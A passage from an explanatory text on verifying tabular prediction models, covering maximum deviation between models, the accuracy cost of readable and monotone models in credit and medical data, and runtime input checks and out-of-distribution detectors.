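The model's highest prediction is for applicants with high debt, but the maximum deviation, 52.4 percentage points, is for applicants with moderate debt and the worst values on the other two features. A loan officer can look at that kind of applicant and decide which of the two models is more sensible.

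If both models are additive, so is their difference, and the program can again handle one feature at a time. In this case Wei and colleagues measure the gap in logits rather than probabilities, because the models add their terms on that scale.

For a tree ensemble, the program treats the reference tree as one more tree and searches for combinations of overlapping leaves. It tracks the largest gap found so far and an upper limit on any gap that remains. If time runs out, the true maximum lies between the two. Wei and colleagues stopped each search after two hours. For random forests on income data, the upper limit fell as the number of trees grew, perhaps because averaging over more trees smooths the output.

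The guarantees are weaker if people can only feed inputs to a model and observe the results. A search program can still look for large gaps, but it may miss the largest. Wei and colleagues cite a result for functions that do not change too abruptly near their maximum. After q queries, the shortfall between the best gap found and the true maximum is at most of the order of

(ln q / q)^(1/(v + 2))

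where v measures how widely the near-maximal inputs are spread. If v is 10, halving this limit takes more than 4,000 times as many queries. The limit is tighter if both models consist of a few known pieces that each change gradually. A readable reference model alone does not improve it.

An organisation that owns a network can give the network's weights to a verifier, but Wei and colleagues left comparisons between a network and a reference model to future work. They also considered replacing an opaque model with a simpler approximation of the kind explanation methods produce. The opaque model's maximum deviation from the reference would then be at most the largest gap between the opaque model and the approximation plus the largest gap between the approximation and the reference. This requires an approximation that stays close to the opaque model on every input, and they knew of no explanation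 method that guaranteed one.

### Disagreements about mortgages and incomes

Wei and colleagues tried their method on records of US mortgage applications from 2018. The reference was a decision tree with eight leaves and an AUC of 0.750, and the new model was an EBM without pair terms. The best EBMs on these data reached an AUC of 0.800.

When Wei and colleagues looked for applicants to whom the EBM gave a much higher chance of approval than the tree did, every applicant they found had a debt ratio above 52% and had requested preapproval. The tree gave these applicants a low chance of approval because of their debt, while the EBM weighted the preapproval request heavily. They suggest that an expert might prefer the tree's prediction.

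The largest gap in the opposite direction was for applicants with a debt ratio of 52%, a loan as large as the value of the house and an income of at most $28,500. The tree gave them a 65.2% chance of approval because their leaf covered a mixed group without the clearest cases. The EBM gave them a much lower chance, and an expert might well agree with it, so the comparison exposed a weakness in the tree, which was the reference model.

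The experts in both examples are hypothetical. The data also record loan approvals, not repayments, so they can't show which model would have led to better loans.

A second study used a standard dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The largest gap between an EBM and the reference tree depended mainly on the capital losses people report on their tax returns. The EBM's curve for this feature was strangely low between about $1,600 and $1,760. People who report capital losses usually have high incomes, so the dip was probably an artefact. The search for the largest gap found it without anyone inspecting the graphs.

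Testing the EBMs and logistic regressions only on the held-out cases would have understated their maximum deviation, which was larger when the researchers also allowed inputs in boxes around those cases. It jumped once the boxes were wide enough for categories, such as the type of credit score, to change.

On the income data, making the models more complex eventually stopped improving accuracy, but the maximum deviation kept growing. For some logistic regressions, the deviation exceeded 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. Finer steps in the EBM curves had little effect on it, since they add detail without making the curves much higher or lower. Some of the large values may come from impossible combinations of features, such as a male wife, because a simple box limits each feature separately and does not exclude them.

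Wei and colleagues treat a large deviation as a prompt for investigation rather than a score to minimise, because it can have a good reason. A small deviation can also mislead. If the pneumonia team had used its logistic regression as a reference for the neural networks, the predictions for patients with asthma would probably have differed little, because both models had the same fault. Someone who wants a model to look safe could deliberately choose a reference with the same fault.

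### Whether readable models cost accuracy

Rudin argues that organisations should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. Part of her case is that, for well-prepared tables of meaningful features, there is often no significant difference in accuracy between complex models and much simpler ones.

Her own example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. But because the team could understand the results, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about its origin. Fixing these improved the predictions significantly, and the most accurate models were simple. A benchmark on a fixed dataset doesn't measure this kind of improvement. The gap in the pneumonia heart rates is a similar discovery.

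Rudin also objects to the number of inputs in some opaque models. If clerks mistype 1% of the more than 130 answers that COMPAS needs, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. This is a good argument for short models, but a readable model with 130 features would have the same problem. She also objects to secrecy. COMPAS does not use the seriousness of the current crime, and she suspects that many judges don't know this. They would see it at once on a published scorecard.

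She proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model when a readable one performs equally well. A milder version would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report the accuracy of readable alternatives.

Recent comparisons suggest that readable models are often somewhat less accurate than opaque ones, and that the gap depends heavily on which readable model a developer tries. *XNNTab* (2025) compares methods on seven datasets by macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives each class equal weight. Boosted trees beat both logistic regression and single decision trees on all seven, leading the better of the two by 0.015 to 0.19.

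These are weak baselines, however, because the comparison includes no additive model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 real datasets. EBMs ranked first for predicting quantities, well ahead of linear models and single trees. For yes-or-no outcomes they led only slightly, and most of the other methods performed about equally well. The ranking changed little when the researchers made the outcomes in the test data differ from those in the training data. The study included no opaque models, so its results show which readable model to try first but not how its accuracy compares with an opaque model's.

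*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compares an opaque model, which had an AUC of 0.917, with a GAM made of splines (smooth curves joined from polynomial pieces), which had an AUC of 0.900. The paper treats the GAM's lower AUC as a real loss and argues against Rudin that an opaque model with explanations keeps the accuracy while giving up little of what the GAM would have shown. But a spline GAM may not be the best readable model to compare against. On the pneumonia records, Caruana and colleagues found that a spline GAM did little better than logistic regression and missed details that their GA2M captured.

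The same paper supports Rudin's warning that a team with an opaque model and an explanation has two things to troubleshoot. During development, the researchers found that the obvious way to read the output of LIME, the method that explains single predictions, reversed every explanation. They caught the error with a test on a model whose behaviour they knew.

An opaque model that raises AUC by 0.017 may be worth using when a lender scores millions of applicants, but its worst case is harder to compute. The choice depends on whether many slightly worse decisions or a few extreme ones would do more harm. For tabular data on patients or borrowers, it is sensible to fit a good additive model first and then measure how much the opaque model improves on it.

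### Images, text and overlooked faults

Additive models do not suit images or text. The brightness of a single pixel is almost no help in judging whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, because the same shadow can appear a centimetre further left. An additive model sums a separate curve for each pixel, so it cannot represent a shadow whose position varies. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), deep networks usually do best where data are plentiful, but on tables GAMs remain competitive, particularly when the tables are small, and boosted trees generally beat deep networks.

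Rudin replies that developers can build some forms of interpretability into image networks without losing accuracy, such as by having them compare a new image with stored examples. This may help a doctor follow a diagnosis, but it doesn't let anyone add up the network's worst case by hand. A hospital could have a network measure something in the image, such as the size of a shadow, and feed the result into an additive model with staircase curves. Even if the measurement were wrong, the height of its curve would limit how far the error could move the final score.

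People can overlook a fault even in a readable model. The pneumonia team of the 1990s had a readable logistic regression and still missed the suspicious patterns for chronic lung disease and chest pain, though it is unclear whether that model showed them. People can also see a fault and accept it. Rudin mentions a 1928 parole scorecard that raised a person's risk score for being a "ne'er do well" or a recent immigrant.

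Reviewers are more likely to overlook a problem in a larger model. The pneumonia GA2M had 56 terms, which a doctor can go through in an afternoon. The hospital readmission model had 4,456. Caruana and colleagues examined its predictions for only three patients, and they acknowledge that experts can't carefully check every term of a very large model. A model of that size is close to opaque in the sense used here, even though each part is readable.

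A computer can add up the limits of an additive model's terms, and it can sort the terms so that people see the most important ones first. A term that affects one patient in 1,000 hardly changes the AUC, even if it lowers that patient's logit by 3, so sorting by effect on accuracy would put it near the bottom. Caruana and colleagues suggest other measures, including the largest contribution a term can make to any patient's score, which would put this term near the top.

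## Monotonicity constraints, what they guarantee and what they cost

People can compute the worst case of an additive model because it leaves out most interactions between features. A monotonicity constraint makes the extremes easy to compute in a model that keeps its interactions, even an opaque one. The constraint requires that the prediction never falls (or never rises) when a chosen feature increases and the others stay fixed. For example, a bank might require that the predicted chance of default never falls as missed payments increase and never rises as income increases.

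A model is fully monotone if it meets such a requirement for every feature, and partially monotone if it does so for only some of them. Suppose the developer reverses features such as income, so that a larger value always means more risk. Full monotonicity of a model f then means that

f(x) ≤ f(y) whenever xᵢ ≤ yᵢ for every feature i

Partial monotonicity makes the same promise only for cases x and y that have equal values on all the unconstrained features.

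### Two corners bound everything between them

Suppose a bank has a fully monotone model with two features, missed payments and income. It predicts an 8% chance of default for an applicant with 2 missed payments and an income of $40,000, and a 15% chance for an applicant with 4 missed payments and an income of $30,000. A third applicant has 3 missed payments and an income of $35,000. Compared with the first applicant, this person has one more missed payment and $5,000 less income. Neither difference can lower the prediction, so it is at least 8%. The same comparison with the second applicant shows that it is at most 15%.

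The two applicants are opposite corners of a box that contains everyone with 2 to 4 missed payments and an income between $30,000 and $40,000. If a is the safest corner of any such box and b the riskiest, then

f(a) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(b)

for every x inside. The argument uses nothing about how the model works, so it holds for a thousand trees or a million weights. It also takes only two runs of the model, where a verifier might have to search through many combinations of units. The limits are exact, because the corners themselves belong to the box.

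Outside the box, the same two predictions reveal less.

| Missed payments | Income | What follows from the two known predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $35,000 | Between 8% and 15% |
| 10 | $30,000 | At least 15% |
| 5 | $35,000 | At least 8% |
| 0 | $25,000 | Nothing |

With 10 missed payments, the prediction could be 16% or 99.9%. The monotonicity constraints set no limit on the prediction for the last applicant, because this person has fewer missed payments than both known applicants but also a lower income.

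The bank could run the model on any one of these people, but the bound covers every applicant in the box in advance and ties untested combinations to tested ones. If the bank has many past borrowers near both corners, and about 8% of those near one corner and 15% of those near the other actually defaulted, the model can't give an absurd score to someone in between, even if no past borrower had that combination.

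But the limits apply only to the model's predictions. If 40% of people with 3 missed payments and an income of $35,000 default for a reason the model doesn't capture, the model will still predict at most 15% for them. The limits carry over to real default rates only if the real risk is monotone too.

With more features, fewer cases are comparable. If two random applicants have ten independent features, each has a 1/2¹⁰ chance of being riskier than the other on all ten, so about one pair in 512 is comparable. Out of 10,000 past applicants, an average of about ten would be safer than a new applicant on every feature, but a few very risky new applicants account for most of that average, and the typical new applicant has fewer than one. Real features are usually correlated, which makes comparable pairs more common. Sivaraman, Farnadi and colleagues nevertheless remark in *Counterexample-Guided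 Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* that real data with many features rarely have a useful order of this kind.

The bank can always make up inputs to serve as the corners and run the model on them. One run with the safest value of every feature and another with the riskiest give the exact range of the model's outputs. With many features, that range may run from nearly 0% to nearly 100%, as it did for the additive model with 46 curves.

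In a partially monotone model, the bound applies only between applicants who match on the unconstrained features. The developer can find the overall maximum by setting the constrained features to their riskiest values and searching over the rest. If the model constrains six of ten features, the search covers only the other four, which can make a hard verification problem manageable.

A monotonicity constraint would have ruled out some of the faults in the earlier examples. Model B, which rates someone who spends all their income on debt payments as an excellent credit risk, violates the constraint. So does the hidden unit that lowers the predicted risk of applicants who combine high debt with high card use. Model A satisfies it, even though its prediction reaches almost 100% if a clerk types 600 instead of 60. The constraint protects lenders from approving someone because of a bad sign, but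 it doesn't limit how heavily that sign can count against an applicant.

### Constrained splits in boosted trees

A sum of monotone functions is monotone, so to make boosted trees monotone it is enough to constrain each tree.

Suppose a tree first splits on a debt ratio of 40, adding 0.1 to the logit below the split and 0.5 above it. If the values were reversed, the program would reject the split. This check is not enough, because the tree keeps growing. A later split in the low-debt branch might separate heavy card users and give them 0.6. A heavy card user whose debt ratio rose from 39 to 41 would then move from 0.6 to 0.5, and the predicted risk would fall.

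To prevent this, the program also limits the values of the leaves in each branch. A common rule takes the midpoint of the two values, here 0.3, as a ceiling for every leaf in the low-debt branch and a floor for every leaf in the high-debt branch. Heavy card users with low debt then get 0.3 instead of 0.6. This rule is stricter than necessary. If heavy card users with high debt had a value of 0.9, a value of 0.6 for those with low debt would be harmless, but the rule would still cap it at 0.3.

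*What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) explains that two popular libraries, XGBoost and LightGBM, work broadly in this way. A third, CatBoost, uses trees that apply the same test at every branch of a level, and adjusts the leaf values after each round of boosting. All three accept constraints only on numeric features, since categories such as occupation have no natural order.

### Networks with weights of one sign

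A neural network is monotone if all its weights are zero or positive and its activation functions never decrease as their inputs rise. Raising an input to the network then never lowers the output of any unit. To make the network monotone in only some features, the developer keeps the first-layer weights of those features and all the weights in later layers zero or positive, but leaves the other first-layer weights unrestricted.

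With ReLU units, this simple method has a serious flaw, because the network's output can rise faster and faster but can't level off once it starts to rise. A ReLU unit is convex, meaning its slope never decreases as its input grows. Adding convex functions with positive weights gives another convex function, and so does passing the result through another ReLU. The whole network is therefore convex.

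Real risks often level off. Suppose the true logits of default for 0, 1 and 2 missed payments are −3, −1 and −0.5, or about 5%, 27% and 38%, because the first missed payment matters most. A convex function can't follow this curve. Its best fit is a straight line, which gives about 8%, 20% and 41% if the three groups are the same size. If the line continues to 10 missed payments, the predicted chance of default is more than 99.9%. *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Runje and Shankaranarayana, 2023) shows the same flaw on the curve x³ between −1 and 1, which bends downwards in its left half. Increasing the units from 2 to 32 hardly improved the fit there.

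Sigmoid units avoid this problem because they level off at both ends, but networks that combine them with positive weights are hard to train. These networks also have a maximum output, so they can't continue a rising trend. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto regard this as a drawback in tasks such as predicting when a machine will wear out (*Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, 2025). A bank might prefer a maximum because it limits the effect of a mistyped number.

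Runje and Shankaranarayana fix this by using three kinds of unit in the same layer. If the ordinary unit is max(0, z), the second is its mirror image, min(0, z), which rises and then goes flat. The third combines the two, following z between −1 and 1 and staying constant outside that range. None of the three ever decreases, so the network stays monotone, and it can now curve both upward and downward. They prove that such networks can approximate any continuous monotone function on a bounded region as closely as desired.

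Sartor and colleagues show that the third kind is unnecessary. It is enough to alternate the first two from layer to layer, and three hidden layers can then fit any finite set of points that a monotone function could pass through. They also found that a network with only ordinary ReLU units works if all its weights are zero or negative and it has at least four layers. Two layers with negative weights reverse the direction twice, which restores it. For example,

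max(0, 1 − max(0, 1 − x))

is 0 for negative x, rises with x up to 1 and then stays at 1. Positive weights can't produce this shape from ReLU units. Their final design does not restrict the weights at all but chooses the form of each unit according to the sign of the weight, which makes training more stable.

These proofs show which functions the networks can represent, but they don't guarantee that training will find them. They also barely constrain the networks' outputs beyond the data, where many monotone functions remain possible.

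### Lattices and limits on the slope

A lattice is a table of values at the points of a grid, with a rule for interpolating between them. If a bank uses three debt ratios and three levels of card use, the lattice has nine stored values. It is monotone if no stored value is lower than the value at any less risky neighbour, and a training program can enforce this with simple inequalities. People can also read the values directly when the table is small.

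But the table grows quickly. With only two grid points per feature, 20 features need 2²⁰, or about a million, stored values. Deep lattice networks therefore combine many small lattices, which makes them less readable. Runje and Shankaranarayana (2023) called them the most widely used method for monotone networks but criticised them as rigid and needing very many parameters. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (Tan, 2026) notes that they have run in production ranking systems.

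Another construction starts with a network g whose output can't change too steeply. If the slope of g in each feature always lies between −λ and λ, the developer can add a linear term:

f(x) = g(x) + λ(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)

The function g can fall by at most λ per unit, and the linear term offsets any such fall, so the slope of f in each feature lies between 0 and 2λ. For partial monotonicity, the sum includes only the constrained features.

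Unlike the other constructions, this model also limits how fast the prediction can rise. If λ is 0.05 per point of debt ratio, one more point can raise the logit by at most 0.1. A good result on one applicant is therefore evidence about similar applicants. The total rise is still unlimited if the input is unlimited, and a mistyped ratio of 600 could raise the logit by 54. According to Sartor and colleagues, this approach also depends on very specific kinds of unit to control the slope.

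### Training first and checking afterwards

A developer can also leave the network's structure alone and add a penalty during training wherever the output moves in the wrong direction. This is easy to do, but the program usually calculates the penalty only at the training cases. The network may then be monotone near the data and violate the constraint elsewhere, as Sartor and colleagues point out, and the bank most needs the guarantee for inputs away from the data.

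After training, the developer can try to prove formally that the model is monotonic, and can strengthen the penalty and retrain if the proof fails. The check is computationally hard in the worst case, and Runje and Shankaranarayana write that the procedure can require several rounds of training.

Sivaraman and colleagues use counterexamples both to train a network and to correct its predictions. During training, a solver looks for inputs that violate the constraint in comparison with each training case, and the program adds them to the data with corrected targets. This tends to improve the network but does not guarantee monotonicity. The guarantee comes from a second step. When someone asks for a prediction at x, the solver searches all inputs that are no riskier than x on the constrained features and identical to it on the others, and returns the highest output it finds:

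f_upper(x) = max f(x′) over all x′ with x′ ≤ x

This "upper envelope" is monotone because raising a feature of x only adds inputs to the search. A lower envelope instead returns the lowest output among all inputs that are at least as risky as x.

Model B's logit peaks at a debt ratio of 60 and then falls, so the upper envelope stays at 50% for every higher ratio. An applicant with a ratio of 80 gets 50% instead of 11.9%. The lower envelope would also be monotone, but it would spread a fault from the untested region into the tested one. Model B gives 1.8% at a ratio of 100, so the lower envelope would give 1.8% to everyone with a ratio between 20 and 100. Sivaraman and colleagues choose whichever envelope fits the training data better, which would rule out the lower one here.

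The tests of the method covered four datasets, including one on car fuel consumption and one on heart disease. Ordinary networks often violated the constraints. Up to 98% of cases had at least one counterexample, depending on the dataset and features, although this figure doesn't measure how large the violations were. On the car data, finding the largest violation anywhere in the network took 48 minutes for one feature, while correcting a single prediction took a few seconds. A few seconds per prediction is acceptable for a doctor with one patient, but probably not for a lender that scores millions of applicants.

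### What the constraint costs in accuracy

A monotonicity constraint limits which models can be chosen, which can reduce accuracy, but it can also increase accuracy by removing patterns that are only noise. *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) explains why such patterns are common in data about penalties and debts. Each additional missed payment often adds less risk than the one before, so borrowers with 8 missed payments and those with 9 may have similar risks. Few people miss that many payments, so both groups are small. Suppose the true default rates are 50% for the first group and 52% for the second, and the bank has 20 borrowers in each. In nearly two samples out of five, the second group will have fewer defaults than the first. A flexible model may learn this dip in risk unless it is constrained to be monotone.

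Koklev measured how much predictive performance is lost to monotonicity constraints on five public credit datasets. For each dataset and boosting library, of which there were three, he trained one model with constraints and one without, using the same training and test cases and the same tuning procedure. He constrained only features whose direction of effect was clear from economic reasoning, the literature and the training data.

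In *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, Tan (2026) compared three models under increasingly strict monotonicity constraints, using American Express records. The first was unconstrained and used all 188 features. The second kept only the 87 features whose direction of effect was clear and constrained them all. The third used just 15 summary scores, all constrained. Tan measured performance with a score that combines the quality of the overall ranking with the share of defaulters among the riskiest 4% of customers.

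| Study | Data | Cases | Constrained features | Loss compared with the free model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koklev | Lending Club loans | 1,054,624 | 3 of 8 | 0.0% to 0.1% of AUC |
| Koklev | Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.1% to 0.2% of AUC |
| Koklev | German borrowers | 1,000 | 4 of 20 | −0.5% to 1.1% of AUC |
| Koklev | Taiwanese credit cards | 30,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8% to 1.2% of AUC |
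| Koklev | Polish companies | 10,503 | 41 of 64 | 2.0% to 2.9% of AUC |
| Tan | American Express, clear features only | 458,913 | 87 of 87 | About 0.014 from 0.783 |
| Tan | American Express, summaries only | 458,913 | 15 of 15 | About 0.090 from 0.783 |

The ranges in Koklev's rows cover the three libraries. A negative loss is an improvement. The German dataset had only 300 test cases, so its results are compatible with no effect.

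On the two largest datasets, the constraint barely reduced predictive performance. Koklev suggests that the loss is small when data are abundant and large when many features are constrained with moderate data. Five datasets can't separate these causes, since the two largest also had the fewest features. A simpler explanation is that, with enough data, only a false constraint reduces performance, and adding more data doesn't remove that loss. The small losses on the large datasets suggest that the chosen directions were about right.

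The Polish results look worse on other measures. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, got about 13% worse. A measure that focuses on finding the bankrupt companies, which were only 4.7% of the total, fell by 14% to 16%. A bank that uses the probabilities to set prices or reserves would notice these changes more than the loss of AUC. Some of the 41 directions may be wrong. When Koklev reversed all of them, the loss of AUC was only about 1.6 times as large as with the supposedly correct directions.

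Tan's larger losses reflect more than the constraint, because the model with 87 features also discarded the other 101, which loses information whether or not the rest are monotone. But a lender that insists on a clear direction for every input has to accept this loss. Volatility, or how much a customer's balance fluctuates, helps to predict default, for example, but more fluctuation doesn't always mean more risk. Leaving volatility unconstrained within the summary scores improved the result by about 0.010 on the same scale. In Tan's synthetic tests, where the process that generated the data was monotone, the constraint reduced AUC by less than 0.0017.

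Sivaraman and colleagues found that, on tasks other than credit, correcting a network's predictions to enforce monotonicity left accuracy unchanged at 85% for heart disease and 84% for income. The error fell slightly for house prices, and it rose or fell for fuel consumption depending on which features were constrained.

Held-out accuracy shows any loss in predictive performance from a monotonicity constraint better than it shows the constraint's benefit. When Tan raised one feature at a time in the unconstrained American Express model, the score moved opposite to the expected direction in 9% to 15% of trials. This never happened in the constrained models. A bank that compared two equally accurate models only on held-out accuracy would miss this difference.

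### Risks that are high at both ends

Too little or too much potassium in the blood can cause a dangerous heart rhythm. A model constrained to predict higher risk at higher potassium levels will underestimate the risk for patients with too little.

Suppose 5% of patients have low potassium and a 20% risk of death, 90% have normal potassium and a 5% risk, and 5% have high potassium and a 30% risk. If a model's predicted risk can never fall as potassium rises, its best fit gives the low and normal groups the same prediction, their joint average of 5.8%. That is less than a third of the true risk for patients with low potassium. The average error for everyone else hardly changes, so an overall accuracy score could easily hide the problem.

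To let the model represent the dangers of both low and high potassium, a developer who knows about them can replace potassium with two features, the amount below the normal range and the amount above it, and require the predicted risk to rise with each. The inputs with the highest predicted risk will then combine very low and very high potassium. No patient can have both at once, so the upper limit on predicted risk remains valid but may be higher than the prediction for any possible patient.

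Age can have the same shape in lending, and Koklev recommends leaving it unconstrained unless there is good evidence for a direction. The Alan Turing Institute's guide, *Monotonicity Constraints*, warns about such relationships and about the method's dependence on experts. Experts can easily go wrong, as the guide itself does when it proposes that a model of healthcare costs should always predict higher costs for older people. A newborn in intensive care can cost far more than a healthy ten-year-old.

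### Wrong directions and misleading records

To test the effect of wrong directions, Koklev reversed every constraint in his XGBoost models. The average loss of AUC rose from 0.9% to 8.6%, and the loss reached 21.2% on the Give Me Some Credit data. A developer would probably notice an error of that size. But on the German data the loss was 2.5%, which was not statistically significant. Reversing every constraint is also a much bigger mistake than getting one wrong, and a single wrong direction for a feature that rarely matters might not show in the AUC at all.

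A model can even score higher when it gets the direction of an effect wrong, as with asthma in the pneumonia records. If the developer requires that asthma never lower the predicted risk, the program will still fit the records as closely as the rule allows, usually by treating asthmatics as if they did not have asthma. This is safer than calling them low-risk, but their true risk without intensive care may be well above average, and the constraint provides no estimate of it. The held-out score will also fall slightly, because asthmatics in the test data received the same intensive care.

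Similarly, lenders give high credit limits to customers they trust, so high limits may go with fewer defaults in the records. To predict what would happen if the bank raised everybody's limit, a model would need defaults to rise with the limit, but a constraint that predicted defaults never fall as the limit rises would at most make the curve flat.

Correlated features can undo part of the repair, just as they can when a developer retrains a model without the asthma feature. If wheezing stays unconstrained, the model may assign the protective effect to wheezing instead. The constraint has to cover every feature that could stand in for asthma, and those features are hard to identify in an opaque model.

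The guarantee also applies only when the other inputs stay fixed. A model in which higher income never raises the predicted risk can still predict higher risk for richer applicants on average, because they ask for larger loans. That may be correct, but it means a loan officer can't check the constraint by comparing real applicants who differ in several ways.

Features that a developer calculates from other features cause a related problem. Suppose a model is constrained to predict higher risk the more a customer's balance has grown since last month. A higher balance last month means less growth, so it can lower the predicted risk, and the model is monotone in growth but not in the balances themselves. Tan stresses that a later model can't repair such a violation, so every step from the raw records to the score has to be monotone. An average or maximum of past balances is monotone in those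 balances, but their volatility is not.

### Steep jumps

A monotone model can predict a 2% chance of default at a debt ratio of 45 and 60% at 46. The constraint allows this, and a boosted tree's predictions can jump at any split. If the bank has tested the model only at ratios of 40 and 50, it knows that every prediction for a ratio in that range lies between the two results, but not where the jump occurs. Testing at more closely spaced ratios would locate the jump more precisely.

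Jumps are most troubling where the data end. For ratios above 60, the bank's records provide a lower limit but no upper one, because they include no riskier borrowers. Trees usually stay flat there, while networks whose last piece slopes upwards keep rising. On synthetic data, Tan found that tree ensembles stopped distinguishing between cases more severe than any in training, while a strictly increasing network still ranked them correctly. The ranking was correct because the true risk also kept rising, and a correct ranking does not guarantee a correct probability.

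### Comparing one feature with another

Ordinary monotonicity can't compare two applicants if each is worse on a different feature. Sometimes common sense can. A payment more than 60 days late is worse than one that is 30 to 59 days late, so replacing a short delay with a long one should never lower the predicted risk. Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, call a rule of this kind pairwise monotonicity. If β is the more serious feature and γ the less serious one, the strong form requires that

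f(β, γ + c) ≤ f(β + c, γ)

for every positive c and all values of the features. In other words, adding c long delays must raise the risk at least as much as adding c short ones.

Chen and Ye give an example of a readable model that breaks this rule. The model adds a contribution from long delays to one from short delays. The records include nobody with one long delay and one short delay.

| Long delays | Short delays | True chance of default | Additive model |
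|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0 | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 0 | 2 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 1 | 35% | 50% |

The additive model fits all the records perfectly and is monotone in both features. Yet it gives a borrower with one delay of each kind a 50% risk, which is higher than the risk it gives a borrower with two long delays. The first borrower could improve their score by letting the short delay become a long one. Chen and Ye add that the mistake might never be corrected from the data, because people who understood the scoring would avoid having one delay of each kind.

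Ordinary monotonicity guarantees only that the risk for one delay of each kind is at least 30%. It sets no upper limit, because no recorded borrower is at least as bad on both features. Pairwise monotonicity adds an upper limit of 40%, the risk for two long delays. The model's output must then lie between 30% and 40%, a range that includes the true value.

The rule is harder to build into an additive model. Suppose each further long delay matters less, until the curve for long delays is flat. Once it is flat, another long delay adds nothing, so a short delay must add nothing either. In an additive model, the contribution of short delays doesn't depend on the number of long ones, so the curve for short delays would have to be flat everywhere. Chen and Ye therefore put the two features into a joint term and keep separate curves for the rest. They penalize violations during training, so the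 model needs a check afterwards, but each joint term contains only a few features. For yes-or-no features, it is enough to give the more serious one the larger weight.

A weaker form of the rule compares the two features only when their values are equal. It suits features that count the same kind of event in different periods. A recent missed payment should generally add more to the predicted risk than an old one, but a fifth recent missed payment may add less than a first old one. If a borrower has two of each, the weak rule requires one more recent missed payment to raise the predicted risk at least as much as one more old one would.

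Pairwise rules help where ordinary monotonicity leaves cases incomparable, and they prevent a minor feature from having a steeper effect than a serious one. They don't help with potassium or with the treatment of asthmatics. They also require someone to judge which feature is more serious. Chen and Zhang would give recent missed payments more weight than old ones, even if the old ones were more predictive in the data, so that people have a chance to recover from past mistakes. If that pattern were real, a lender that followed this advice would knowingly accept less accurate predictions for the sake of fairness.

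## Checks on inputs and caps on outputs while a model runs

A hospital that buys an opaque model usually can't retrain it or add monotonicity constraints. It can still put limits around the model, because this requires access only to the inputs and outputs. Software can block an input before it reaches the model, refer a doubtful case to a person, or replace an output that is too extreme.

### Range and missing-value checks

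A range check compares each feature with the lowest and highest values in the training data and stops the case if any value lies outside. If the highest debt ratio in the data were 60, the check would catch a ratio of 600. Niv Mizrahi, chief technology officer of the health company Emedgene, suggests in VentureBeat that a medical model should then return no result. Some systems instead replace the value with the nearest permitted one, which limits its effect but hides the mistake. If a clerk had entered 6.00 without the decimal point, the model would score the applicant as if the ratio were 60.

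A missing-value check stops a case when a required value is blank, but it works only if the developer knows how the database records missing values. The pneumonia database stored missing findings as zero, so a search for blanks would have missed them. A range check would also have accepted a pulse of 80, which fell in a gap in the middle of the recorded heart rates.

Narrower ranges catch more errors but cause more false alarms. If each of 46 independent features has a 1% chance of falling outside its range, 37% of patients trigger at least one alarm. Range checks also cannot detect an unusual combination of ordinary values.

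### Scores for unfamiliar combinations

To catch such combinations, software can measure how far a case lies from the training data as a whole and refer it if the distance exceeds a threshold. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. One common measure, the Mahalanobis distance, takes correlations into account. For two features it is the square root of

(u² − 2ruv + v²) / (1 − r²)

where u and v are the numbers of standard deviations by which the case differs from the average, and r is the correlation. Suppose debt ratio and card use have a correlation of −0.8 among past borrowers, because the bank refused people who were high on both. An applicant two standard deviations above average on debt and two below on card use has a distance of 2.1. Someone two above on both has a distance of 6.3, and a threshold of 3 would send only this applicant to a loan officer.

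Other detectors measure an input's distance to the nearest training cases, or use density models to estimate how common similar inputs are. Density models can fail badly. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes some that rate abnormal inputs as more probable than normal ones.

The model's own confidence is the detector that needs the least extra computation, but networks can be very confident on inputs far from their training data. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) multiplied one feature of intensive-care records by 1,000 and used AUC to measure how well detectors told the altered records from real ones. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A standard network's confidence scored 0.14 on one database and 0.22 on the other, so the network was usually more confident on the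 altered records than on the real ones. The best distance and density scores reached 0.92 and 0.87. They may have fallen short of 1 partly because the multiplication left values of zero unchanged.

In the same study, detection depended on how the unfamiliar patients differed from the familiar ones. When the unfamiliar patients came from a different database, the best detectors found them almost perfectly. When the familiar patients were those over 70 and the unfamiliar ones were younger patients from the same database, no detector scored above 0.57.

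None of these scores would have caught the asthma problem, because they compare only recorded values.

### Recent tests of detectors

Most loan applicants are new to the bank, so a useful detector must accept new people while flagging new kinds of case. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, tested 17 detectors on 14 tables where every test row came from a person, group or period absent from the training data. Their own method did best, with an AUC of 0.818. When its threshold was set to classify 95% of one class correctly, it misclassified about half of the other.

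On one table of gestures, TabPFN had a median confidence of 0.98 on rows from familiar sources and 0.76 on rows from a class it had never seen. On rows from new sources whose class it did know, its confidence was only 0.51, so a detector that relied on confidence would have flagged the wrong rows. Wu and colleagues also found that random splits, which put the same sources in the training and test data, raised the AUROC of eight detectors by 5 to 16 points on six tasks. A bank or hospital should therefore test a detector on whole groups kept out of the training data.

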